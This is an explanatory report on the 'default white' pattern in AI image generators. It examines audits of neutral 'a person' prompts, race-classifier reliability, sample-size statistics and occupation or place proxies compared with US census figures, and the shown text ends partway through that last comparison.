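# The "default white" pattern in AI image generators: evidence from sampling, colour measurement and model internals

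## What "default white" means and how an image generator produces a person

An AI image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A prompt such as "a person, photorealistic" leaves almost everything about the person open, so the generator has to fill in the rest. "Default white" is the pattern in which prompts for a person that don't mention race, ethnicity or skin colour produce mostly people whom viewers or software label white. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as "bias in default generation", which researchers have studied less than generators' tendency to associate particular jobs with particular groups.

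To see what a generator produces by default, a researcher can send it the same neutral prompt many times, keep every image, and run each face through a race classifier, a program that assigns a face to one of a handful of racial categories. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, did this with two commercial products, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Per 100 requests, his pooled counts come to about 96 white faces, one or two Latino, one Black and at most one Middle Eastern. An Asian face appeared about once in 500 requests.

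The phrase "a person" doesn't specify a country, and people disagree about what the right proportions are. "Default white" describes only the output, so a reader can accept the count without settling that dispute.

### Perceived race, skin colour and identity

"White" in such a count means perceived race, the category that a classifier or a human viewer assigns to a face. A generated face has no true race to check the label against, because it doesn't belong to a real person. The classifiers also learned from human guesses. Paid online workers labelled the faces in FairFace, a widely used photo collection with seven racial categories. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) therefore treats FairFace's labels as a record of how people see others, which may differ from how the people in the photos identify.

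Skin colour is a property of the pixels, and researchers measure it against ordered charts of reference tones. It overlaps with perceived race but doesn't match it, so we can't work out how many white people a generator produces from skin colour alone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives both measures for prompts like "a happy person" or "a doctor". GPT-4o's image generator returned people labelled white 67% of the time and people labelled light-skinned 59% of the time. It returned people labelled Black 19% of the time, but only 12% of the people had skin labelled dark, and none had skin labelled very dark. If both sets of labels cover the same images, at least 7% of the images showed a person labelled Black with skin labelled light or medium.

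### Markedness

Linguists call a form "unmarked" when it serves as the default. "Lion" is unmarked because it names both the male and the species, while "lioness" is marked by its extra ending. Wolfe and Caliskan trace the idea from Nikolai Trubetzkoy, who applied it to speech sounds, through Roman Jakobson, who extended it to meaning, to later writers who applied it to social groups. Deborah Tannen writes that the unmarked form "carries the meaning that goes without saying". In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) uses a related sociological term, exnomination, for treating a dominant group as the unspoken default and everyone else as an exception.

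Applied to race, the idea predicts that people will write "a man on a bench" for a white man and "a Black man on a bench" for a Black man. Studies of image descriptions mostly support this. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of photographs. Writers often used a racial or ethnic adjective for non-white people. Dutch and German writers, with a few exceptions, called someone white only to distinguish them from another person in the same picture. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that human caption writers named race for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black.

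Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so the way writers mention race in captions could contribute to the default white pattern. If writers name the race of some non-white people and of almost no white people, captions that say only "person" or "woman" will describe a whiter group than the collection as a whole. How much whiter depends on how often writers name race. In a collection of 60 white people and 40 others, if captions name the race of half of the 40 and of none of the white people, the remaining captions describe 60 white people and 20 others, a group that is 75% white. At the rates in the 2021 captioning paper, the white share would rise from 60% to about 60.1%. Captions like those could not turn a mixed collection into output that is 96% white. Text from the open web may name race much more often, but someone would have to measure that.

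CLIP shows a far larger gap. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, and several generators use part of it. Wolfe and Caliskan gave it FairFace photographs and had it rank "a photo of a person" against labels that name a race. The plain label ranked first for 47.9% of white faces, and for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared the plain label with "a photo of a white person" on three datasets. The plain label scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces, and the paper concludes that white is CLIP's default racial category. That seems a bit strong because, although the gap between groups is large, the "white" label still scored higher for about half of the white faces in two datasets and two thirds in the other.

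Newer models that describe pictures have the same asymmetry. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), the descriptions of Black people often contained "Black" or "African-American", while those of white people did not contain "white" or "Caucasian". If a developer trains a generator on captions like these, the asymmetry enters the training data again.

### From prompt to picture

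Some products change the prompt before it reaches the generator. OpenAI tells developers that its main chat model automatically revises prompts sent through the image generation tool. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds detail to prompts and is on by default for Google's Imagen 4 generator. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* lists "more diverse" images as one aim of rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft retired in March 2026. Customers could not switch the rewriting off. So the prompt "a person" may reach the generator as a long paragraph with an age, a setting and possibly an ethnicity.

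The stages of image generation are easiest to follow in Stable Diffusion, an open model from Stability AI. Its text encoder, the text half of CLIP, converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as the first place where a skew can enter. If the numbers for "person" are close to those for white people, the output is already more likely to show a white person before the model starts making the image.

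A second network, the denoiser, starts from a grid of random noise. It predicts which part of the grid is noise, the program removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats until a picture emerges. The embeddings guide every step. Developers trained the denoiser to do this on pictures to which they had added noise, so its output tends to follow the mix of training pictures paired with similar text. It may also exaggerate imbalances in that mix. Smith and colleagues cite a test on gender in which women made up about 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" and about 10% of the generated ones.

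Guidance controls how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = empty + *w* × (prompted − empty)

With *w* = 1, the result is the prompted prediction. Developers usually set *w* well above 1, which makes images fit the prompt better and resemble one another more. If most of the faces that fit "a person" are white, a high *w* might leave few or no others, though this doesn't follow from the formula alone.

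All of this happens in a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Smith and colleagues argue that compression can discard detail it handles poorly, including some skin tones and non-Western facial features, and that the decoder cannot restore the lost detail. If this loss were the main cause of the "default white" pattern, explicit requests for dark-skinned people should also fail.

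The filters are the last component. OpenAI blocks some prompts before generation and some images after it. A filter can alter the racial mix if it removes pictures of one group more often than another, and Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) give some reason to worry about this. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, they found that Stable Diffusion returned black squares in place of images its filter had flagged as sexual. They then ran a separate detector, which gave images of Venezuelan women an average probability of 0.77 of being sexualised, against 0.16 for British women.

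Not every product has these parts. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash upgrades AI image editing with better prompt accuracy*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image builds on image generation native to the Gemini language model. Results about CLIP's text encoder therefore apply directly to Stable Diffusion but only by analogy to the products that Balestri audited.

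The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed, is different. With the same seed and prompt, Stable Diffusion returns the same image, but its public website picks a new seed for every request. Ghosh and Caliskan did not fix the seed in their experiment, to match what users get. Autoregressive generators usually draw each piece at random from the likely candidates. Prompt rewriting can also vary the result, and in Google Cloud's own example, one request for two images produces two differently worded prompts. A single picture of a white person therefore shows little about how often a generator depicts people as white, and estimating that requires counting across many pictures.

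### Explanations the evidence has to separate

A count of 96 white faces in 100 could come about in several ways, and they call for different tests.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance in a small sample | The white share falls as the number of images grows |
| Faulty race labels | Human viewers or a second classifier give many of the "white" faces another label |
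| Lighting or colour rendering | Correcting the colours, or fixing the photographic style, makes the skew shrink |
| The model's learned distribution | An open model shows the skew before any later tuning, in line with its training pictures and captions |
| Later tuning | The same model gives a different mix before and after tuning |
| Product layers around the model | The mix changes when someone turns off rewriting or filtering |

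Chance is the easiest factor to deal with. A generator that produces white faces 80% of the time will produce ten in a row about one time in nine, so a user who posts the results of ten prompts online has shown very little. The same generator would produce 100 in a row only about one time in five billion.

Researchers have handled lighting in two ways. Balestri corrected the colours after generation, using the brightest part of the background as a reference for white. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) controlled the style through prompts that specified a standard ID photo with a neutral expression, a clean background and no artistic effects.

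Learned distribution and later tuning are much harder to distinguish from outside, because users see only their combined result. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says that the company trained on the joint distribution of online images and text and then applied "aggressive post-training", which is further training on selected material. In the addendum, OpenAI proposes adding more diverse examples to post-training to remedy the demographic skew. This implies that the company thinks tuning can shift the mix, but tuning could reduce the skew without having caused it. Balestri faces the same problem with gender. Gemini returned women 93.7% of the time, and he suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male bias. If so, the correction hardly affected race, but users cannot check this explanation from the finished product.

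### Three meanings of "structural"

Balestri concludes that the default white pattern is "a structural feature of the models' representational space". "Structural" could mean that the skew recurs every time someone resamples, or that the model's internal representations encode it, for instance in the numbers that stand for "person". In by far the strongest reading, it could mean that the model cannot produce anything else.

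His 3,200 images, generated from four wordings in two products, support the claim that the pattern recurs. They don't show anything directly about internal representations, because he examined only the products' outputs. He also didn't ask for people of any named group, which would be the obvious test of whether the models can produce them. His counts do show that GPT Image 1.5 can produce Black faces, since it returned 38 in 1,600 attempts without being asked for them. Gemini returned none, which puts its average rate for these prompts below roughly one in 500 but doesn't show what it does when a prompt says "a Black woman".

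Ghosh and Caliskan tested Stable Diffusion directly by generating 50 images for each of 136 prompts and using CLIP to measure how closely the sets resembled each other, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Images of "a person" resembled those of a person from Europe (0.71) or North America (0.68) much more than those of a person from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41). CLIP has biases of its own, as they acknowledge, but human ratings of the same comparisons agreed closely with the scores. When the prompt named Africa or Papua New Guinea, the sample images showed dark-skinned faces, so the model could produce them. Images of "a person from Oceania", however, resembled those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) far more than those of Papua New Guineans (0.31).

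## Repeated sampling of neutral prompts in commercial generators

Balestri wrote four prompts: "a human being, photorealistic", "a person, photorealistic", "an individual, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". He sent each prompt 400 times to each of two generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana by Google) and GPT Image 1.5, producing 1,600 images per generator. He chose phrases that people use interchangeably in everyday speech, and added "photorealistic" to get images resembling photographs of faces rather than drawings.

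He accessed the Google model through Google Cloud and the OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service, using the latest versions available on 28 January 2026. He fixed the image size, left the other settings at their defaults, let the random seed vary and kept every image. DeepFace, an open-source library for analysing faces, then assigned each face a race, a gender and an age. It found a face in all 3,200 images, so none was excluded. When an image showed several people, he counted only the largest face. A white person in front of a mixed crowd would therefore count as one white person, though prompts like these probably produce few crowds.

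### The race counts

| Race label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) | 3,085 (96.4%) |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 (2.6%) | 6 (0.4%) | 48 (1.5%) |
| Black | 0 | 38 (2.4%) | 38 (1.2%) |
| Middle Eastern | 23 (1.4%) | 0 | 23 (0.7%) |
| Asian | 0 | 6 (0.4%) | 6 (0.2%) |

The abstract gives the white share as more than 96% for both models. This is correct for GPT and for the pooled figure, but Gemini's share is 95.9%. Two more white faces would have put Gemini above 96%, so the error is minor.

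Balestri reports that the two racial distributions differ significantly, with a chi-square statistic of 94.07. Nearly all of the difference is in the 3% or 4% of faces that are not white, which are Latino and Middle Eastern in Gemini and mostly Black in GPT. To calculate the statistic, we take the gap between each count in the table and the count expected if both products had the same mix, square it, divide it by the expected count and add up the results. For Black faces, the expected count is 19 per product and the actual counts are 0 and 38, so each product adds 19² / 19 = 19 to the total. Black faces therefore account for 38 of the 94.07, Latino faces for 27, Middle Eastern faces for 23 and Asian faces for 6. White faces account for only 0.07 because the two products return them at practically the same rate.

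Gemini produced no Black faces in 1,600 images, which puts an upper limit of roughly one in 500 on its rate. If Gemini produces a Black face with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,600 images is (1 − *p*)^1600. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.19%, so any higher rate is hard to reconcile with the data. At GPT's rate of 2.4%, Gemini would produce about 38 Black faces on average, and the chance of getting none would be far below one in a trillion.

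### Gender varies where race does not

The same images, labelled by the same software, look very different when sorted by gender. DeepFace classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. The share of men for each wording was:

| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Gemini: men | GPT: men |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% |
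| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% |

GPT produced almost no women for "a human being" but a large majority of women for "someone". Balestri suggests that "someone" has female associations inside the model, which is possible, but he could not inspect the model to check. He also writes that wording had a negligible effect on Gemini, which slightly understates the effect. Gemini returned 4 men in 400 for "a person" and 54 in 400 for "a human being", a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini still returned a large majority of women for every wording.

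*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) had already reported opposite gender defaults in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, based on 50 images from each for the single word "person". DALL-E 2 returned 70% men and Stable Diffusion 66% women, while at least 70% of the people from both were white. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed how 1,344 images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion portrayed women and men. Women outnumbered men for "person" and "warm person", but men outnumbered women for "competent person".

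The pattern for age is more like the one for race. DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 years for people in Gemini's images and 31.7 for those in GPT's, and children and old people rarely appeared in either set.

### Whether the wording changes the race counts

Balestri describes the racial pattern as stable across the four wordings, but he reports race counts only by product. Because the word "someone" changed GPT's gender mix, a reader might reasonably want the race counts for each prompt.

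Even without a breakdown by prompt, the totals show that white faces were a large majority under all four prompts in both products. Gemini returned 65 faces that DeepFace did not label white. If all 65 came from one prompt, that prompt still produced 335 white faces in 400, or about 84%. GPT returned 50 faces not labelled white, so each of its prompts produced at least 350 white faces in 400, or 87.5%.

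The totals can't establish that the pattern is stable across prompts. GPT's 38 Black faces might be spread evenly, at nine or ten per prompt, or they might all come from the "someone" prompt, where they would make up nearly a tenth of the images. Gemini's measured skin tones shifted noticeably with the wording, which is some reason to suspect that its racial mix did too. The project's public repository includes all 3,200 images and the analysis code, so counting race by prompt should take little work.

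For "a person", GPT's output varied much less in race than in gender. Of the 400 people it returned, about 255 were men and 145 were women, but at least 350 (87.5%) were white. A general lack of variety therefore doesn't explain the racial skew. This argument doesn't apply to Gemini, because its output for the same prompt varied little in race and was 99% women.

### Sood's thesis

Gauri Sood, an undergraduate in psychology and government at Harvard, ran a similar test for her 2026 thesis, *WHO IS HUMAN? Biases in Frontier Image Generation Models*. According to Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias*, she asked GPT-Image-1 inside ChatGPT and Nano Banana inside Gemini to "render a realistic image of a human". OpenAI's model overwhelmingly produced a young white man. In a later experiment, Google's model defaulted just as consistently to a young white woman.

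She then replaced "human" with synonyms, changed the structure of the prompt, and specified one trait, such as gender, while leaving others, such as race and age, open. The model still used its defaults for the open traits. The thesis reports six studies, which followed dozens of exploratory trials. One of the six used a different prompting method and produced images of much more varied people, which suggests that the model can generate a wider range than it usually does.

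The college's account gives no counts, and Sood says that descriptive figures made the result obvious without statistical tests. Without those figures we can't tell whether "overwhelming" means 80% or 99%, so the thesis doesn't make Balestri's estimate more precise. It does extend the evidence to an earlier OpenAI model and to the chat products that ordinary users open, whereas Balestri used the developer interfaces. Both studies found white defaults in both companies' products, with men from OpenAI and women from Google. Sood's prompt is closest to Balestri's "a human being", for which GPT Image 1.5 returned 99.2% men, so the word "human" may partly explain the male default she saw.

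Sood's result does not fit well with OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI offers GPT-4o's image generator to developers as GPT-Image-1, and its system card addendum reported a white share of 67% for that generator. OpenAI tested prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and it may have labelled faces differently. But if most of Sood's images really showed young white men, the white share for "a human" was probably well above two thirds, and the generator's racial mix depends a good deal on the prompt.

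### Products with a less white default

An older count shows how much products can differ. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave three generators prompts whose subject was "a human" and collected 1,016 images from each. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, assigned each image one of three racial labels or none.

| Label | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | CoDi |
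|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 497 (48.9%) | 901 (88.7%) | 777 (76.5%) |
| Asian | 314 (30.9%) | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| African-American | 197 (19.4%) | 29 (2.9%) | 150 (14.8%) |
| No label | 8 (0.8%) | 85 (8.4%) | 69 (6.8%) |

A hand check of 100 race labels found all of them correct. Stable Diffusion XL fits the default white pattern well, but DALL-E 3 fits it only in the weak sense that white people were the largest group, at 48.9%. With just over a thousand images, the sampling error on that figure is about three percentage points either way, so it can't explain the 40-point gap between the two models.

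This result is the clearest evidence that a white share near 96% is not common to all image generators. Among OpenAI's generators, the measured white share was 49% for DALL-E 3, 67% for GPT-4o and 97% for GPT Image 1.5. The three tests used different prompts and labelling methods, so some of the rise may come from differences between the tests. DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting, which aimed partly at more diverse images, may also explain some of it, in which case the 49% is a poor measure of the underlying image model.

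### How many images are enough

A few images can rule out some values of a generator's true white share but not others. If that share is *p*, the chance of generating *n* white people in a row is *pⁿ*.

| True white share | Ten white people in a row | Fifty in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | about 1 in 120 billion |
| 80% | 11% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 96.4% | 69% | 16% |

Someone who runs a prompt ten times and gets ten white people has evidence against a true share of white people below about 74%, which would produce that result less than one time in twenty. But they can't tell from it whether the share is 80% or 96%.

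Even the 74% holds only if they would have reported the result however it came out. Suppose 100 people each generate ten images with a generator whose white share is 60%, and only those who get ten out of ten post about it. There is about a 45% chance that at least one of them will post. Screenshots on social media are selected much like this. An audit avoids this selection if it fixes its prompts and sample size in advance and keeps every image.

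For larger samples the usual approximation is:

95% interval = share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number of images)

For 3,085 white faces in 3,200, the fraction under the root is 0.964 × 0.036 / 3,200, or about 0.0000108. Its square root is 0.0033, and 1.96 times that is 0.0064, so the interval runs from about 95.8% to 97.1%. This interval describes an even mixture of Gemini and GPT. Nobody uses such a mixture, so the separate intervals are more informative. They are about 95.0% to 96.9% for Gemini and 96.0% to 97.7% for GPT.

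Naik and Nushi's estimates are much less precise because they come from only 50 images. A white share of 70% in 50 images is compatible with a true share from roughly 56% to 81%. The absence of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people from DALL-E 2's images is even weaker evidence, because a group that makes up almost 6% of a generator's output will be missing from 50 images about one time in twenty. With 1,600 images, the comparable limit is 0.19%, as calculated above for Gemini.

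Generating more images than this adds little precision. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. Increasing Balestri's sample to 12,800 images would have narrowed his pooled interval from ±0.64 to ±0.32 percentage points, a difference too small to matter for almost any question about the default white pattern.

### What more images cannot fix

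The formula accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which images a generator produces. It does not account for poorly chosen prompts or incorrect labels.

GPT's gender figures show how badly the first assumption can fail. An auditor who used only the prompt "a human being" would have reported 99.2% men, with a margin of about one point, while one who used only "someone" would have reported 27.5%, with a margin of about four. Each interval would have been correct for its own prompt but far off for the other, and generating another 10,000 images from either prompt would have narrowed the interval without correcting that error.

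Treating the four wordings as a random sample of the ways to ask for a person gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty. GPT's male shares for the four wordings have a standard deviation of 33 points, so the 95% margin around their 70.6% average is about ±52 points. The formula based on the number of images gives ±2.2 points.

The race result is much more robust to the same calculation. In the worst case for Gemini, where all 65 of its remaining faces came from one prompt, the margin around 95.9% is about ±13 points, which still leaves a white share above 80%. The calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because Balestri chose near-synonyms and results would vary more across a random set of wordings. It also covers only English requests like these four, for one person with no setting, job or activity.

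All four prompts also contain "photorealistic", and Sood's contains "realistic", so any effect of these words on race is present in every image and can't be separated out. People may use these words in captions for particular kinds of picture, such as digital portraits, whose racial mix could differ from that of other pictures. Naik and Nushi got a white majority from "person" alone, which suggests that neither word is needed to produce one, although they tested much older models. Running "a person" with and without the extra word would show whether it matters in a current product, and would take only a few hundred images.

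The image model may also not have received the prompt as Balestri typed it. Baumann (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited three systems that rewrite prompts before generating an image, including GPT Image 1.5, and notes that users usually cannot see this step or switch it off. If rewriting was active in Balestri's test, his 400 identical requests may have become 400 different descriptions. His figures would still be accurate for what a customer gets by typing "a person, photorealistic", but less informative about how the image model handles those words.

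Wrong labels are a separate problem, and a larger sample does nothing for them. The observed white share has two parts:

observed white share = (white faces labelled white) + (other faces labelled white)

If DeepFace labelled every white face correctly but also labelled half of all other faces white, an observed white share of 96.4% would correspond to 92.8% as judged by a panel of human viewers. Increasing the sample to 320,000 images would narrow the interval to 0.06 points either side of 96.4%, but it would not correct the labelling error.

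By the same arithmetic, DeepFace would have to mislabel most non-white faces as white to create the pattern by itself. If 80% of a generator's faces were really white, DeepFace would have to mislabel about 82% of the rest to produce a figure of 96.4%. If 50% were really white, it would have to mislabel about 93% of the rest. Error rates that high would be remarkable, but DeepFace would need to be tested on generated faces to rule them out.

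The finding that white people dominate can hold even if DeepFace is a mediocre classifier, but the counts for rarer groups are much less reliable, and their exact order may be wrong. If DeepFace mislabelled one white face in 250 as Asian, that would account for all six of GPT's Asian faces. The same error rate would account for the six Latino faces. DeepFace could also have labelled a few Black or Asian people in Gemini's images as "Latino" or "white".

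### Newer versions

By September 2026, both audited models had successors from OpenAI and Google, which Journal du Net compared in *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026). Balestri warns that his results apply only to the versions he tested. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts that described people by traits. Strong gender skews persisted through the updates, but some gender and racial biases moved from one group to another.

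Several 2026 papers test the newer models, but none reports how often a plain request for a person returns someone white. The closest evidence is an illustrative example, not a measured rate, in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding, with no mention of race, all four generators in the study, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, drew a white couple.

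Their main scores can't be turned into one either. They measure how closely an image fits a recorded stereotype, and for some scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, the stereotype is a Black person. A high score there would mean fewer white faces. The researchers also kept only scenes that had already produced stereotyped images in another model, Qwen-Image, so the set isn't a fair sample of ordinary requests.

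In their tests, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, mostly on prompts about race, religion and profession. Balestri got a usable face from every request. If a newer model refuses some requests, and the refusals depend on who would have appeared, the remaining images will misrepresent whom the model tends to draw. Anyone who repeats Balestri's count should therefore report refusals, though they may be rare for a prompt as bland as "a person".

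For *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated scenes of fires, floods and accidents with seven models, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. In the pooled images, 68% of the people in danger had medium skin, 27% light and 5% dark. This doesn't contradict Balestri, because people with medium skin on such scales can easily be labelled "white". In his data, the average skin tone in Gemini's images was also medium.

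Each model's score measures how far its output was from equal shares, so a higher score means a more lopsided mix. Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5 both scored 22.2 for skin tone, but for gender Nano Banana 2 scored 9.3 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 28.3. As in Balestri's data, the two companies' models differ much more on gender than on skin tone. However, equal scores don't guarantee that the same skin tones were common in both models' output.

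*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) covers GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, with story prompts in English and Korean. It reports the share of images that were biased or neutral, which again doesn't show who appears when no story is given.

For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Most of their prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, but about 21,000 images came from prompts that left out one of the three, sometimes the race or nationality. The researchers studied the faces' attractiveness and did not report their race, but the images from prompts without a race or nationality may be enough to test for a white default.

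A race classifier may be unreliable on those images, because Alvero and colleagues found that automated measures of attractiveness changed much more between models than human ratings did. On automated measures, the gap between generated faces and photographs of real people fell from 1.15 standard deviations for GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 for GPT Image 2. On a seven-point scale, human raters put the generated faces above the photographs by 2.06 points for GPT Image 1.5 and 1.81 points for GPT Image 2. The team suspects that software trained on real photographs may miss what people notice in newer synthetic faces, but didn't test this. If race classifiers have a similar weakness, a new count could show a change in the white share where human viewers would see none, so it should include a sample of faces labelled by people. Even with those labels, the prompts in this collection that leave out race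 still name a sex and an occupation, and occupation alone can shift the racial mix.

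## Changing the occupation, place, surname or income in the prompt

Balestri's four prompts mean nearly the same thing, so a white majority under all four is weak evidence that the default persists when the request changes. Synonyms have similar embeddings and usually produce similar people, although GPT's gender mix shows that the results can still differ. His results fit a generator that draws white people unless the prompt names another race, but they also fit one that does so only when the prompt gives no other clue about race, and that would draw mostly Black people if the prompt named a mostly Black city.

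To test these possibilities, a researcher can add a word to the prompt that correlates with race without naming it, such as a job, a city, a surname or an income. Asking for "a Black woman" wouldn't separate them, because both generators would probably comply. If the share of white people in the images doesn't change, the default overrides the clue. If it does, the researcher can compare the change with real differences between the people described.

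### Occupations in the early audits

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They then used CLIP to match each face to the nearest of three groups: white, Black or Asian. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, while 56% of software developers in the US identified as white. Some descriptions already overrode the white default in 2022. "A poor person" produced faces with dark skin, and most of the faces still had dark skin when the prompt asked for "a white poor person".

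Naik and Nushi used human labels to analyse 50 DALL-E 2 images per occupation, and for 72% of occupations none of the images showed a Black person (the figure for Stable Diffusion was 37%). Yet for childcare workers, announcers, nurses and housekeepers, the share of white people in DALL-E 2's images was more than 50% below their share in the US workforce. Personality words also changed the mix. "Competent" and "rational" produced mostly white people, while "ambitious" and "determined" were most strongly associated with Black people, so the split doesn't simply follow whether a word is flattering.

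*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative of the early audits because it measured how closely the images matched the racial makeup of the US workforce. The team sorted 146 professions into five groups by the share of US workers in each profession who are Black. They grouped the images by visual similarity, to avoid assigning a race to each face, and counted how many fell into clusters where "Black" was among the most common ethnic terms in the reference prompts.

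| Professions, ranked by Black share of workers | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Second fifth | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 14.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Highest fifth | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

Between the lowest and highest fifths of occupations, the Black share of US workers rises by 17.4 percentage points. The matching figure rises by 10.2 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11.3 points in Stable Diffusion 2, or roughly 60% of the real change. In DALL-E 2 it rises by 0.6 points, or about 3%. The clusters also contain images from prompts for other groups, so the percentages aren't counts of Black people, but they clearly show that Stable Diffusion's images varied with occupation far more than DALL-E 2's did.

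The DALL-E 2 result conflicts with an earlier finding by Bianchi and colleagues. A few months before, they had seen a range of skin tones in DALL-E's occupation images, which they attributed to measures OpenAI had added for diversity. The two teams may have accessed DALL-E in different ways, with different corrections in place. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

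In later versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of people who appear white still varies by job. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of the model, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, using five wordings for each job. DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the people white. The share ranged from 46.8% for social workers to 68.8% for judges, a gap too wide to be chance with 400 images per occupation. Engineers (50.5%) and scientists (54.2%) were also below average, mainly because DeepFace labelled more of them Asian, so the white share didn't simply follow prestige. It rose slightly across the four generations, from 56.7% to 62.0%.

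These figures are far below Balestri's 96%, although he used the same classifier. Labelling noise could explain part of the difference, because Gupta and Brown set DeepFace to return a label even when it could not find a face, and their workplace scenes probably contained some small or hidden faces. But the job in the prompt also seems to matter. Their white share for Stable Diffusion XL was 60.7%, against 88.7% in the 2024 count that used the subject "a human". That count had no Latino or Middle Eastern category, and those two groups made up about 15% of Gupta and Brown's images. Counting all of those images as white would raise the 60.7% to only about 76%.

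### Comparing the images with the census

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, by Nia Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia, reports the broadest test of this kind, covering places and surnames as well as jobs. The test takes its proxies for race from US discrimination law, where courts have long accepted that a neighbourhood or an "ethnic" name can stand in for race, for instance when a lender turns down applicants from certain areas.

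The team chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, drawing on the most common ones for each racial group. They put each into a prompt, such as "A person from Baltimore", and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs. That gave 15,000 images per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each person white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Two human raters mostly agreed with its labels, except about who looked Hispanic.

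For each prompt, Mucher and colleagues compared the racial mix of the images with US census data for the same job, place or surname. They present the census as a reference and not as a target, partly because US law limits racial targets. To express the difference as one number they used the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × sum over groups of |share in the images − share in the census|

A TVD of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no group in common. The formula halves the sum because each error appears in it twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortfall in another.

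Mucher and colleagues report that Imagen's occupation images overrepresented white people by 20%, which presumably means 20 percentage points on average.

The shares on each side add up to 100%, so the other groups together are 20 points short. The absolute differences therefore add up to at least 0.40, and half of that is 0.20. Imagen's mean TVD for occupations was 0.313, so the surplus of white people accounts for at least 0.20 of it, or nearly two thirds.

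| Mean TVD | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |

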